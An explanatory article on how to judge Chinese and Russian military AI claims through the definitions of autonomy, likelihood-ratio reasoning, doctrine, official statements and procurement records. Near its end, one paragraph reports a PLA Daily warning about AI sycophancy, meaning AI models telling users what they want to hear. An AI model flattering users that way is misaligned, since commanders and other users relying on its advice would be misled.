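# Verifying Chinese and Russian military AI claims: what official statements, trade records and safety documents can and cannot show

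## What a military AI claim asserts and how evidence bears on it

Officials and arms makers often describe new weapons with claims such as "this drone finds and strikes targets by AI," and other governments have to decide how far to believe them. Their judgment matters a good deal in Ukraine, where drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. China's military calls its AI-based modernization "intelligentization." Outsiders can rarely test Chinese or Russian weapons, so they rely on speeches, brochures, purchase notices, trade records, videos and wreckage. Much of this evidence comes from sources with a reason to impress or reassure.

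The sentence about the drone sounds like a single claim. It can contain five:

1. The drone exists. Someone has built at least one that is more than a drawing or a mock-up at an arms fair.
2. It works. It has the advertised capability, which means what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not any unit uses it.
3. The military has fielded it. Ordinary units receive working drones for regular use.
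4. It selects targets without a person. After launch, the drone's own software chooses the specific object to attack.
5. Its makers and users have tested it and keep it under control. They know how it fails, and they can limit or stop it.

A claim about a weapon can be true on one of these counts and false on another. The Uran-9, a small Russian armed ground robot, exists, and by 2021 Russia had tried it in combat in Syria, with mixed results, and formed a unit around it. People routinely described it as able to drive to a target that a person had designated and destroy it unaided. But the analyst Samuel Bendett pointed out in Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia’s Robot Army* (2021) that all the public data on its tests still showed a human operator steering it by remote control. The formation of the unit did not prove that the robot was autonomous.

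Combat use does not show that the advertised function works, either. The Russian arms maker Kalashnikov promoted its Lancet as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target." The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that searches or waits over an area and then destroys itself when it strikes a target. Russia had used it in Syria, but under remote control, according to Gregory Allen in CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022). Those strikes showed that the drone could fly and explode, but not that its software could find a target. Allen also doubted the claim because image-recognition software performs well only on scenes that resemble its training data, and armies get few chances to photograph enemy equipment from the angles a drone would see. He added that the war in Ukraine was giving Russia its best chance yet to collect such pictures, so this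 doubt carries less weight now than it did in 2022.

The word "fielding" causes at least as much confusion. Bondar and Mande of CSIS write that "despite the marketing noise" nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, one that plans its route, finds its target and strikes without help. They judge that Russia has come closest, with a drone called the V2U. Later in the same paper they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine." Both statements can be true only if "fielding" or "autonomous" changes meaning between them. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) treats a weapon as fielded once it is available for operational use, even if it is a prototype. A dozen experimental drones used in real attacks would meet this low standard. The claim that ordinary units are regularly supplied with such drones is much stronger,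 and it requires evidence about numbers, deliveries and training.

The same directive suggests what "tested and controlled" would have to mean in practice. Developers must show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, that it stays within the time limit and area its commander intended, and that it breaks off or asks an operator if it cannot stay within those limits. The directive is evidence that this rule exists, but it doesn't show whether a particular American drone has met it, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior-level review in cases of urgent military need. A similar Chinese or Russian rule would have to be read the same way.

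### Who or what picks the target

Most disputes about military AI concern the fourth claim, that the weapon selects its own targets, and most of the confusion comes from conflating four arrangements. Under remote control, a person watches the camera feed and steers the weapon all the way to the target. With terminal guidance, a person picks the target and software steers the last part of the flight, so the weapon can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. With autonomous target selection, the weapon's software chooses the target after launch. A decision support system gathers and ranks information or proposes actions for a commander, and may not be connected to a weapon.

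People also sort weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories. A human is in the loop if the weapon, which the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, engages only targets that an operator has selected. A human is on the loop if the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. A human is out of the loop if the weapon needs no further intervention once activated.

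| Arrangement | Who or what chooses the object | Place of the human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person, who also steers | In the loop | Uran-9 in its public tests |
| Terminal guidance | A person; software steers the last stretch | In the loop | Early versions of the US Switchblade 600 |
| Supervised autonomous selection | Software, while a person can stop it | On the loop | The US Altius, as its maker marketed it |
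| Unsupervised autonomous selection | Software | Out of the loop | The Israeli Harpy |
| Decision support | A person, helped by software that ranks or proposes | In the loop, if the person really decides | The US Maven Smart System |

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can override it. A maker who promises that "an operator supervises every mission" has therefore not denied that the software picks the targets.

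In 2022 many readers confused terminal guidance with autonomous target selection. WIRED reported that the maker of the KUB-BLA, a small Russian loitering munition, claimed it could identify targets using AI. Other outlets repeated the story but dropped WIRED's caveat that it was unclear whether the drone had operated that way in Ukraine. Allen of CSIS checked the two company announcements behind the report. One described AI image recognition for industrial and agricultural drones and did not mention the KUB-BLA. According to the other, from 2019, either an operator entered the target's coordinates by hand or they came from the "payload targeting image," a phrase that fits many weapons without advanced AI. An executive of Rostec, the state arms group that partly owns Kalashnikov, had compared the KUB-BLA to the Israeli Orbiter 1K, whose operators choose targets from a video feed. On Allen's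 reading, a person picked the target and the software only tracked it.

Calling a weapon "AI" does little to show whether it selects its own targets. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons", 2026), a Ukrainian investigation by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the news site AIN, reports that some Russian drones and missiles can navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically or stay on course after the link to the operator fails. Citing Ukrainian intelligence, it separately reports that some can search for and choose targets themselves. Only this last ability is certainly autonomous target selection. Nor are all these abilities new. American Tomahawk cruise missiles could already navigate by matching camera images to the terrain in the 1980s. A weapon can also select its own targets without modern AI. The Harpy, which dates from the late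 1980s, circles for hours, searches for enemy radar signals and attacks their source.

There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, but the working definitions draw the line between human and machine target selection in similar places. Under the Pentagon's directive, an operator may choose a single target or a "specific target group," such as one particular formation of tanks, and leave the rest to the weapon. "Any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a human choice. A United Nations group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has also been drafting a definition, though its *Rolling text* (2025) says that no part has consensus until the whole does. The chair's revised draft of June 2026 covers weapons able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the ability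 to select as the core of that definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts use "specific group" to mean one determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack. If people name only a class of objects and the software decides which of them to hit, the weapon falls under the definition.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hard case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear under the directive whether a person has still chosen the targets. An analyst who reports that a weapon "selects its own targets" should therefore state what the operator specified before launch and what the software decided afterwards.

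Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous also depends on how people use it. Anduril, the American company behind the Altius drone, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that when the drone finds a possible target, the operator must still approve or abort the attack. According to Just Security, the drone could be autonomous but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous weapon. Use also matters for some homing missiles that lock on only after launch, because one fired carelessly into a crowded area may lock on to something other than the chosen target. The Pentagon classes these missiles as semi-autonomous provided that crews fire them so that the chosen target is probably the only one in the seeker's view.

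American statements need the same care. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, a Defense Department official said that under the 2023 directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require an operator in the loop. The Congressional Research Service notes that this wording does not mean manual control of the weapon, and that US policy does not prohibit weapons that select targets on their own. The official may have described actual practice correctly, but the directive cannot prove it.

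Decision-support software also makes it harder to tell whether a human or a machine chose a target. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians into one shared map, and Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. Bondar and Mande of CSIS expect such software to take over choosing targets and weapons, and they want the legal definition of an autonomous weapon to cover it. Their concern is reasonable, because if a commander approves a list of targets faster than anyone could check it, the human is only nominally in the loop and the software has made the choice. An ordinary remote-controlled drone might then carry out the strike, and inspecting the drone would not show that software had chosen the target.

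### Why code is harder to observe than a missile or a ship

A warship takes years to build, mostly in view of satellites. Missiles are easier to hide, but inspectors can measure their size, weight and warheads. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside and differed only in their warheads. The 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* uses this case to argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent.

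Two drones from the same production line can have the same wings, camera and processor and differ only in their software, with one waiting for a person to mark a target on a screen and the other selecting targets itself. Photographs cannot show which is which. A software update can turn either into the other without any factory construction or truck convoys that a satellite could see. Even a captured drone is evidence only of the software it carried when it went down, and drones used a month earlier or later may carry different software.

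Under Pentagon rules, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval, even if the airframe is unchanged. Changes made after the initial operational tests call for further testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. A test report, Chinese or American, is therefore evidence only of how one version of the software performed under the conditions of the test.

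The same difficulty applies to software on a server. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) compares data centres with nuclear plants, where inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. Inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one. Centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium also scatter telltale particles that experts can detect from some distance, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious counterpart for AI.

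Hardware limits what software can do. A drone cannot recognize a fuel truck by sight without a camera, or receive a pilot's radio commands in flight without a radio receiver. Physical evidence can therefore rule out some claims about software and make others more likely, though how much more likely still has to be assessed.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a judgment

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

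likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless for that claim, however dramatic it looks. To apply the ratio, an analyst converts the starting probability into odds, multiplies, and converts back:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that a new drone selects its own targets, which gives odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The maker then publishes a brochure that calls the drone "autonomous". Suppose brochures use that word for 90 percent of drones that select their own targets and 60 percent of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of about 27 percent.

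Suppose the probability that the claim is true again starts at 20 percent, but engineers examine a wrecked drone instead of reading a brochure. They find code for choosing targets and no antenna through which a pilot could have controlled the drone. If they would find this combination in 60 percent of cases where the claim is true and 2 percent of cases where it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 30. The odds rise from 0.25 to 7.5, and the probability rises to about 88 percent.

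Of 1,000 drones like this one, 200 would select their own targets and 800 would not. The brochure test would be passed by 180 of the 200, but also by 480 of the 800, so only 180 of the 660 drones with such a brochure (27%) would select their own targets. The wreck test would be passed by 120 of the 200 and just 16 of the 800, so 120 of the 136 drones that passed (88%) would select their own targets.

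The brochure is more likely than the wreck evidence to appear when the claim is true (90 percent against 60), but it is weak evidence because it also appears so often when the claim is false. That assumption is plausible because defense contractors, as Just Security puts it, will often use "whatever terms win procurement contracts." A camera and a fast processor in a wreck would also be fairly weak evidence, because drones with only terminal guidance or visual navigation can carry them.

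The least certain input is usually how often the evidence would appear if the claim were false. If engineers would find that code and no antenna in 10 percent of false cases rather than 2, the ratio drops from 30 to 6, and the probability that the claim is true drops from 88 percent to 60. The result also depends on the starting probability. If that is 5 percent, the original wreck evidence raises it only to about 61 percent. Nobody has real figures for most of these rates, and intelligence agencies generally express the result in set phrases such as "likely." The calculation is still useful because analysts have to consider how often they would see the same evidence if the claim were false.

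Analysts can multiply several ratios together only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that none makes another more likely except through the truth of the claim. If the brochure and the wreck meet this condition, the example gives a probability of about 92 percent with both. Ten news stories that all rest on one press release count as one piece of evidence. Likewise, the outlets that repeated WIRED's report on the KUB-BLA added no evidence for the claim.

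Each ratio also applies to only one claim. Target-selecting code found in a wreck may be strong evidence that the drone chooses its own targets but almost no evidence that ordinary units receive such drones regularly, because a drone from a trial batch would leave the same wreck. Ukrainian officials describe the targeting system of a drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 as experimental, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

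### When silence counts as evidence

Silence is evidence against a claim only where one would expect publication if the claim were true. In the invented example, the word "autonomous" is missing from the brochures of 10 percent of the drones that select their own targets and 40 percent of those that do not. The ratio for a brochure without the word is therefore 0.25, and the probability that the drone selects its own targets falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent. The word's absence moves the estimate further than its presence did. Suppose instead that a program is secret, and that its managers would reveal anything in only 5 percent of true cases and nothing would appear in false ones. Silence then lowers the estimate from 20 percent to about 19 percent.

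Allen of CSIS treated a manufacturer's silence as evidence. Kalashnikov was promoting its KUB-BLA drone heavily to Russian and foreign customers and had boasted about its use in Ukraine. It had also talked openly of wanting a "fully automated combat module" built on neural networks. If the drone could pick its own targets, Kalashnikov would very probably have advertised it, and it had not. Allen concluded only that Russia had probably not used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine by that point in 2022, though a late upgrade to the drone was possible. The argument depends on the manufacturer wanting publicity, so it would be much weaker for a drone that a state laboratory builds only for its own army.

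The public can infer much less from American silence, because a military with a secret weapon and a military without one could both stay silent. According to Just Security, there is no known report that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no known direct statement from the Pentagon that it has not. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing such weapons. Congress can infer more, because the law requires an annual report to its defense committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If a report listed none, the committees would have real evidence that none had been approved or deployed, since the law obliges the Pentagon to tell them.

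Finding no evidence counts against a claim only if the search could have found it. If engineers read the whole memory of a recovered drone and find no code for choosing targets, that counts against the claim that this drone could choose its own targets. If the memory burned in the crash, they couldn't have found the code even if it had been there.

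## Doctrine and official statements as evidence of capability

China's leaders divide the modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) into three overlapping phases: mechanization, "informatization" (the spread of computers and networks) and intelligentization. Xi Jinping urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, and the 2019 defense white paper and 2021 five-year plan repeated the aim. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that by 2024 the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war. Bresnick adds that the definition of intelligentization is deliberately vague. A unit with a few camera drones and a unit with swarms that choose their own targets could both call themselves intelligentized.

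*Science of Military Strategy*, a book from China's National Defense University, is the nearest thing to a public doctrine. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) treats the 2020 edition as a turning point because it describes intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. The book is good evidence of the war the university wants officers to prepare for, but much weaker evidence of what they could do today.

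### What Chinese leaders and officers say

On July 30, 2026, Xi told the Politburo, a leading body of the Communist Party, that the PLA should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually establish an intelligent military system." *Xi Focus* (2026), the English account from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that he asked for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions and closer supervision of major projects. Xinhua's Chinese account ties these tasks to the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The phrase "gradually establish" shows that Xi was still describing an intelligent military as something to be built, nine years after he first called for one. His request for realistic tests is harder to interpret. He might have made it because the PLA has many new systems ready for trial or because its earlier trials were poor.

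Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reports that China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources in mass air strikes. The unveiling makes it likely that some version of this decision support system exists, but it doesn't show how good the plans are or whether air units use them.

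Later that August, Bloomberg reported on new articles in China Military Science, a leading PLA journal. In one, according to InternetUA's summary, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian wrote that the PLA must gather huge amounts of battlefield data and should use algorithms to draw up the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In another, scholars from two PLA universities proposed closer teamwork between commanders and machines. Almost all of this is advice. If the PLA could already do these things well, its officers would have less reason to recommend them, although they might still want more. Zhu heads a PLA engineering university that specializes in communications and command, so he may well gain if the PLA follows his advice.

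The most repeated official message is the reassurance that AI can assist a commander but never replace one. PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, regularly prints articles arguing this. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 for phrases such as "the commander decides." Articles that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share of those articles with this message grew only from about 5 percent to 6. The method counts phrases and can't show what each article meant by them.

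Nothing appears in PLA Daily without authorization. Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, therefore treats the message's repetition as evidence of the position the institution has committed itself to, but draws no conclusion about what officers privately believe. This evidence does not establish whether anyone should rely on the message as a promise of restraint.

Lim argues that Xi is testing this position. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim describes them as the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. By September the Politburo had expelled both from the party and the military, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). When Lim wrote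 in August, only Xi and a career discipline inspector remained on the seven-member commission. Meanwhile the PLA was investing heavily in software to support command decisions. Lim suggests that Xi hopes machines will make up for officers he doesn't trust, which is the substitution that PLA Daily rejects. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, similarly raises the possibility that leaders troubled by corruption in the high ranks could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyalty.

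The purges and the investment are both real, but the connection between them is an inference about Xi's motives. The public record would look much the same if Xi had purged generals for ordinary political reasons and bought AI because other large militaries were buying it. Lim is suitably cautious in writing that AI "may ultimately be Xi's wager."

Lim also searched PLA Daily for the argument that purges could lead to bad data for military AI. Officers who fear a purge have a reason to inflate their readiness reports, and decision support software that draws on those reports would inherit the errors. Software that recognizes ships in sonar or camera data would be much less affected. The newspaper has printed well over a hundred articles that discuss AI alongside data integrity, but none makes this argument. An editor at PLA Daily could hardly publish it even if officers widely believed it,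 so its absence is almost no evidence about whether the PLA has noticed the problem. Lim accepts that open sources cannot settle the question.

### What Russian leaders and officers say

Vladimir Putin's best-known remark on AI, made in 2017, is that "whoever leads in AI will rule the world." He made no claim in it about Russia's own position, and a leader who feared falling behind could have said the same thing. In *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the Ukrainian analyst Sokolov nonetheless counts the remark as triumphalist rhetoric.

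General Vasily Elistratov, head of AI development at the Russian Defense Ministry, told a military forum in Moscow in 2024 that Russia was "ahead of our foreign partners," according to a Fox News report that WZDM republished. The quoted remarks don't identify the partners or the kind of AI, so outsiders can't check the claim. Rebekah Koffler, a former US defense intelligence officer, told Fox that a Russian lead over the United States was "highly unlikely." Her opinion is plausible, but the report offers weak support for it, comparing about $54 million for AI in Russia's 2024 federal budget with $1.8 billion in American defense budgets. These are different kinds of budget, and the Russian figure may leave out secret military spending.

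Russian institutions have also published less flattering accounts. Sokolov reports that in December 2025 a government-linked AI center at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. This does not refute Elistratov, because a country that lags badly in chatbots can still build useful drones. Software that keeps a drone's camera fixed on a vehicle needs far less computing power than a chatbot.

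Russia's armaments program for 2027 to 2036, which the Kremlin finalized in December 2025, has broader aims. According to Sokolov, it includes plans for AI in strategic nuclear forces, space systems, air defense, communications, electronic warfare, command systems, unmanned robots and some other weapons. The list shows that Russian planners take AI seriously, but not which projects will be funded first or which of these systems already contain some AI.

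Statements about weapons already at the front can sound more precise than they are. In August 2025 a defense industry source told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that all new drone models in the combat zone had "AI-powered automatic target locking" and could guide themselves to the target "without operator participation." The remarks Sokolov quotes could describe either terminal guidance or autonomous target selection, because they don't specify whether the operator or the drone picks the target. They also refer to "all new models" without indicating how many drones ordinary units have received.

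### Reasons to boast and reasons to hide

A weapon may deter an enemy who believes in it, whether or not it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennas onto the upper decks, in plain view, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The American ships were superior, but the Soviet ones looked more formidable, which could win Moscow influence in peacetime. Software is not visible in this way, so a government that wants credit for it has to rely on speeches, unveilings and demonstrations.

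Sales, budgets and careers are further reasons to exaggerate. Kalashnikov's advertising for the Lancet was aimed at customers, and a ministry official who reports a lead over foreign rivals is also praising his own department. Lower down, an officer benefits from reporting that an exercise went well. Lim notes that at the end of 2025 China's Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results." It presumably did so because people had been faking both. Leaders who receive inflated reports may then make false official claims in good faith.

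States have equally good reasons to keep quiet. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but some military abilities depend almost entirely on secrecy. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these "clandestine capabilities." In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and its leaders hid this for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring then told Moscow, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. Target-recognition software may be similarly fragile. Several of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study warned that neural networks can be fooled by inputs designed to make them fail. An enemy who knew how a drone recognizes a truck would know better how to disguise one.

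A government with such a secret faces a trade-off, because an ability nobody knows about deters nobody. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that two things help to decide which way it goes. A state is more likely to reveal a capability that is not unique, because it can duplicate it or fall back on something else. It is also more likely to do so if the adversary will struggle to respond. Their earlier article gives an example at each extreme:

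- In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defense forces would have found it expensive and bureaucratically painful to change their procedures. Washington also gained a lot politically by showing that Moscow had lied.
- In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command systems. It would have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily once they knew of them. The Americans kept it secret.

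Green and Long tested the theory in detail on American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War, and the case fitted it. But one American case does not show that Beijing and Moscow decide in the same way.

By this theory, a state loses little by announcing that it has AI software that recognizes vehicles, because many countries can build it. But if an enemy learns how a particular version works, it may be able to respond quickly with new camouflage or decoys. A sensible state would therefore announce the ability and hide the details, which is also Holmes's general advice on secret weapons.

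What a state advertises about a capability may also be misleading. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false information about how they worked. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how partial disclosure can also make rivals spend money defending against a capability they only half understand. He cites Chinese and Russian disclosures as evidence that states reveal information for strategic effect.

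A confident announcement with no technical detail is poor evidence of capability, because it could come from a strong program following Holmes's advice or a weak one with no details worth giving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of strong programs and 60 percent of weak ones would make such an announcement. An analyst who had put the chance of a strong program at 30 percent should raise it to only about 33 percent after seeing the announcement.

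In March 2025 China introduced regulations against the unlawful release of military information online. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) predicts that they will reduce the images and posts that outsiders use to follow the PLA. If that is right, authorized statements will make up a larger share of the remaining public evidence.

### When experts describe their own side's problems

Bresnick looked for franker material in Chinese academic and technical journals. He read 130 Chinese-language articles on military AI published between 2020 and 2022, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. More than three-quarters of these appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies. Twenty of the 59 came from people at the PLA or its academies, 16 from the defense industry and 12 from civilian universities. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

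Most of the experts thought that the United States was ahead. One article, from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy," which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. Others were more specific:

| Area | Obstacles the Chinese experts described |
|---|---|
| Data | Staff keep some military records on paper and seldom digitize them. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. |
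| Sensors | Chinese sensors fall well below the best foreign ones. Underwater sensors are weak, and crowded seas make it hard to tell military from civilian ships. |
| Communications | Jamming can cut a drone's link to its ground station. Long-range links under water are difficult or impossible. |
| Standards | Developers build systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions," so the systems may not work together. |
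| Testing | Tests are expensive, lack common standards and cannot cover every battlefield situation. |

Many of the experts also doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for war. They worried that commanders could not understand its recommendations, that it might attack civilians or friendly troops, and that its mistakes could start or escalate a conflict.

These complaints deserve more weight than a boast because people seldom say something damaging to themselves unless they believe it. A Chinese author who criticizes the PLA may suffer professionally, and censors or cautious editors may cut the criticism. The authors were also writing mainly for other Chinese specialists, so Bresnick thinks they probably did not mean to mislead. In likelihood-ratio terms, such complaints should be rare when they are false.

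But admitting a weakness can serve the speaker's interest. The complaint about poor sensors came from the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance, who went on to call for government funding of companies that develop sensor materials. He had a good reason to describe Chinese sensors as backward whether or not they were. Engineers who want new test ranges and academics who want grants have a similar incentive. Experts in both China and the United States can use the fear of falling behind to ask for money. Bresnick observes that American experts increasingly worry that China has overtaken the United States, while Chinese experts worry that the United States is ahead.

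The value of each complaint as evidence therefore depends partly on what its author stood to gain from it. The remark about paper records came from experts at the Dalian Naval Academy. It is concrete, it embarrasses their own service, and digitizing records is a less glamorous cause than new sensors. That makes it better evidence than a general statement that China lags. The Russian admission about generative AI falls between the two, because it embarrasses the Kremlin but comes from a center that promotes and monitors AI adoption.

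Bresnick's method also limits what his study can show. He chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how pessimistic Chinese experts are on average. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism is risky. That is reasonable, but people also recommend improvements to good systems. Several of the obstacles affect every military, including the American one. Civilian authors may not know about secret advances, and officers who do would probably not be allowed to write about them. Bresnick warns that it would be "unwise" to take the arguments purely at face value.

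### What has changed since 2022

The articles are now at least four years old, a long time in military AI. In March 2026, Bresnick and two colleagues argued in Foreign Affairs that Chinese intelligentization was further along than most observers assumed. According to Lim's summary, they drew on thousands of procurement requests and found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List* likewise finds requests for AI in every domain of warfare. Even if an author was right in 2021 that the PLA lacked some tool, the PLA may have it now.

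Some of the old worries remain. Lim counts nine PLA Daily articles that linked AI to training data or data quality in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Writers warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets, and that a system might score well in evaluations but perform badly in practice. The increase in articles doesn't necessarily mean that the data has got worse, because people also write more about data when they start to use it.

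A newer worry is that AI models tell users what they want to hear. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that a PLA Daily article called for action to stop such flattery from harming operations. The warning is slight evidence that officers use such models or expect to, because otherwise the danger would be remote. But the PLA Daily writer may have borrowed the topic from the civilian debate.

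News reports can also make a program sound more advanced than its developers do. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes an AI aide for battalion commanders. Its headline presents the deployment as fact, but the text says "reportedly deployed." The source is a journal paper by a team linked to the PLA, who suggest that the aide may be the first of its kind in frontline use. The claimed advantage is 43 percent in decision speed, which does not show that the decisions were better. A paper by the developers is reasonable evidence that a prototype exists, but weak evidence that battalions use it regularly. In Euronews's *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026), experts said that the extent of China's military AI was still unclear despite its public displays of drones and robot dogs.

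### Which claims doctrine can support

Doctrine is good evidence of where a military is heading, especially when the same aims recur for years. PLA officers rely on these texts to know what to study and prepare for, so a government that filled them with false aims would mislead its own forces as well as its enemies. The texts also give analysts the terms they need to search purchase notices and technical papers, where a project may be described as "intelligentized" but never as "AI."

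Doctrine can also show what a government considers important, though budgets are a better guide. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019. In 2020, Russian media reported that the government had cut the four-year budget of the federal AI project meant to implement the strategy from 124.8 billion rubles to 27.7 billion. Anyone judging from the strategy alone would have overestimated how high a priority AI was for the government.

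Zhu's proposals, Xi's instructions and the armaments program are of little use for judging performance because they set goals and include no error rates or test conditions.

General statements also cannot show that a system has been fielded. For that, an official would have to make a specific claim, such as "this brigade received 200 of these drones by June." Such a claim would carry more weight, even from an official with every reason to boast, because satellite images, captured drones or soldiers' own posts might prove it false. Elistratov's statement that Russia was ahead was too general to be tested this way.

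## Chinese and Russian procurement records

Military purchase notices are much more specific than speeches, in which a general can call for "intelligent" weapons without explaining what they should do. A buyer has to tell companies what to make, to what standard and by when. Notices are also more trustworthy than boasts, because buyers write them for suppliers rather than for foreign governments, and a misleading notice would attract useless bids. But most of the notices that outsiders have studied come from the early stages of a purchase, before anyone could know whether the product worked.

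### From a request to a fielded system

The first public sign of a purchase is usually a request for proposal, a notice in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids. In November 2024 the PLA issued one for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosives. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records for a report published in October 2025, but could not find out whether anyone had supplied the robots. The request is good evidence that some office in the PLA wanted them, but it does not show that the PLA had them.

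The performance figures in a procurement request are what the buyer hopes to get, not results. CSET found one Chinese request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and others for cameras that could identify a person from the side of the face with up to 97 percent accuracy. Similarly, the notice the US Navy published in 2025 for a "Virtual Agent for Data Fusion and Understanding" is not proof that American ships carry one.

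If the buyer finds a supplier, it may publish an award notice with the winner's name and often the price. This is stronger evidence than a tender, because it shows that a supplier has agreed to do the work and the buyer has agreed to pay. But it may not reveal what the work is. In November 2023, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm," a title that doesn't show what the algorithm is for.

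After that the supplier has to deliver, the buyer has to check and test the product, and ordinary units have to receive enough of it to use it regularly. Each step would leave its own evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposal | An office wanted the product | Whether anyone could make it or won the contract |
| Award notice | The buyer chose a supplier, often at a stated price | Whether the supplier delivered, and sometimes what the product was |
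| Delivery or acceptance record | The product arrived and the buyer accepted it | Whether it works in combat conditions |
| Test report | One version reached a certain standard under stated conditions | Whether units received that version |
| Repeated use by ordinary units | The military has fielded the product | How its software works, and how well |

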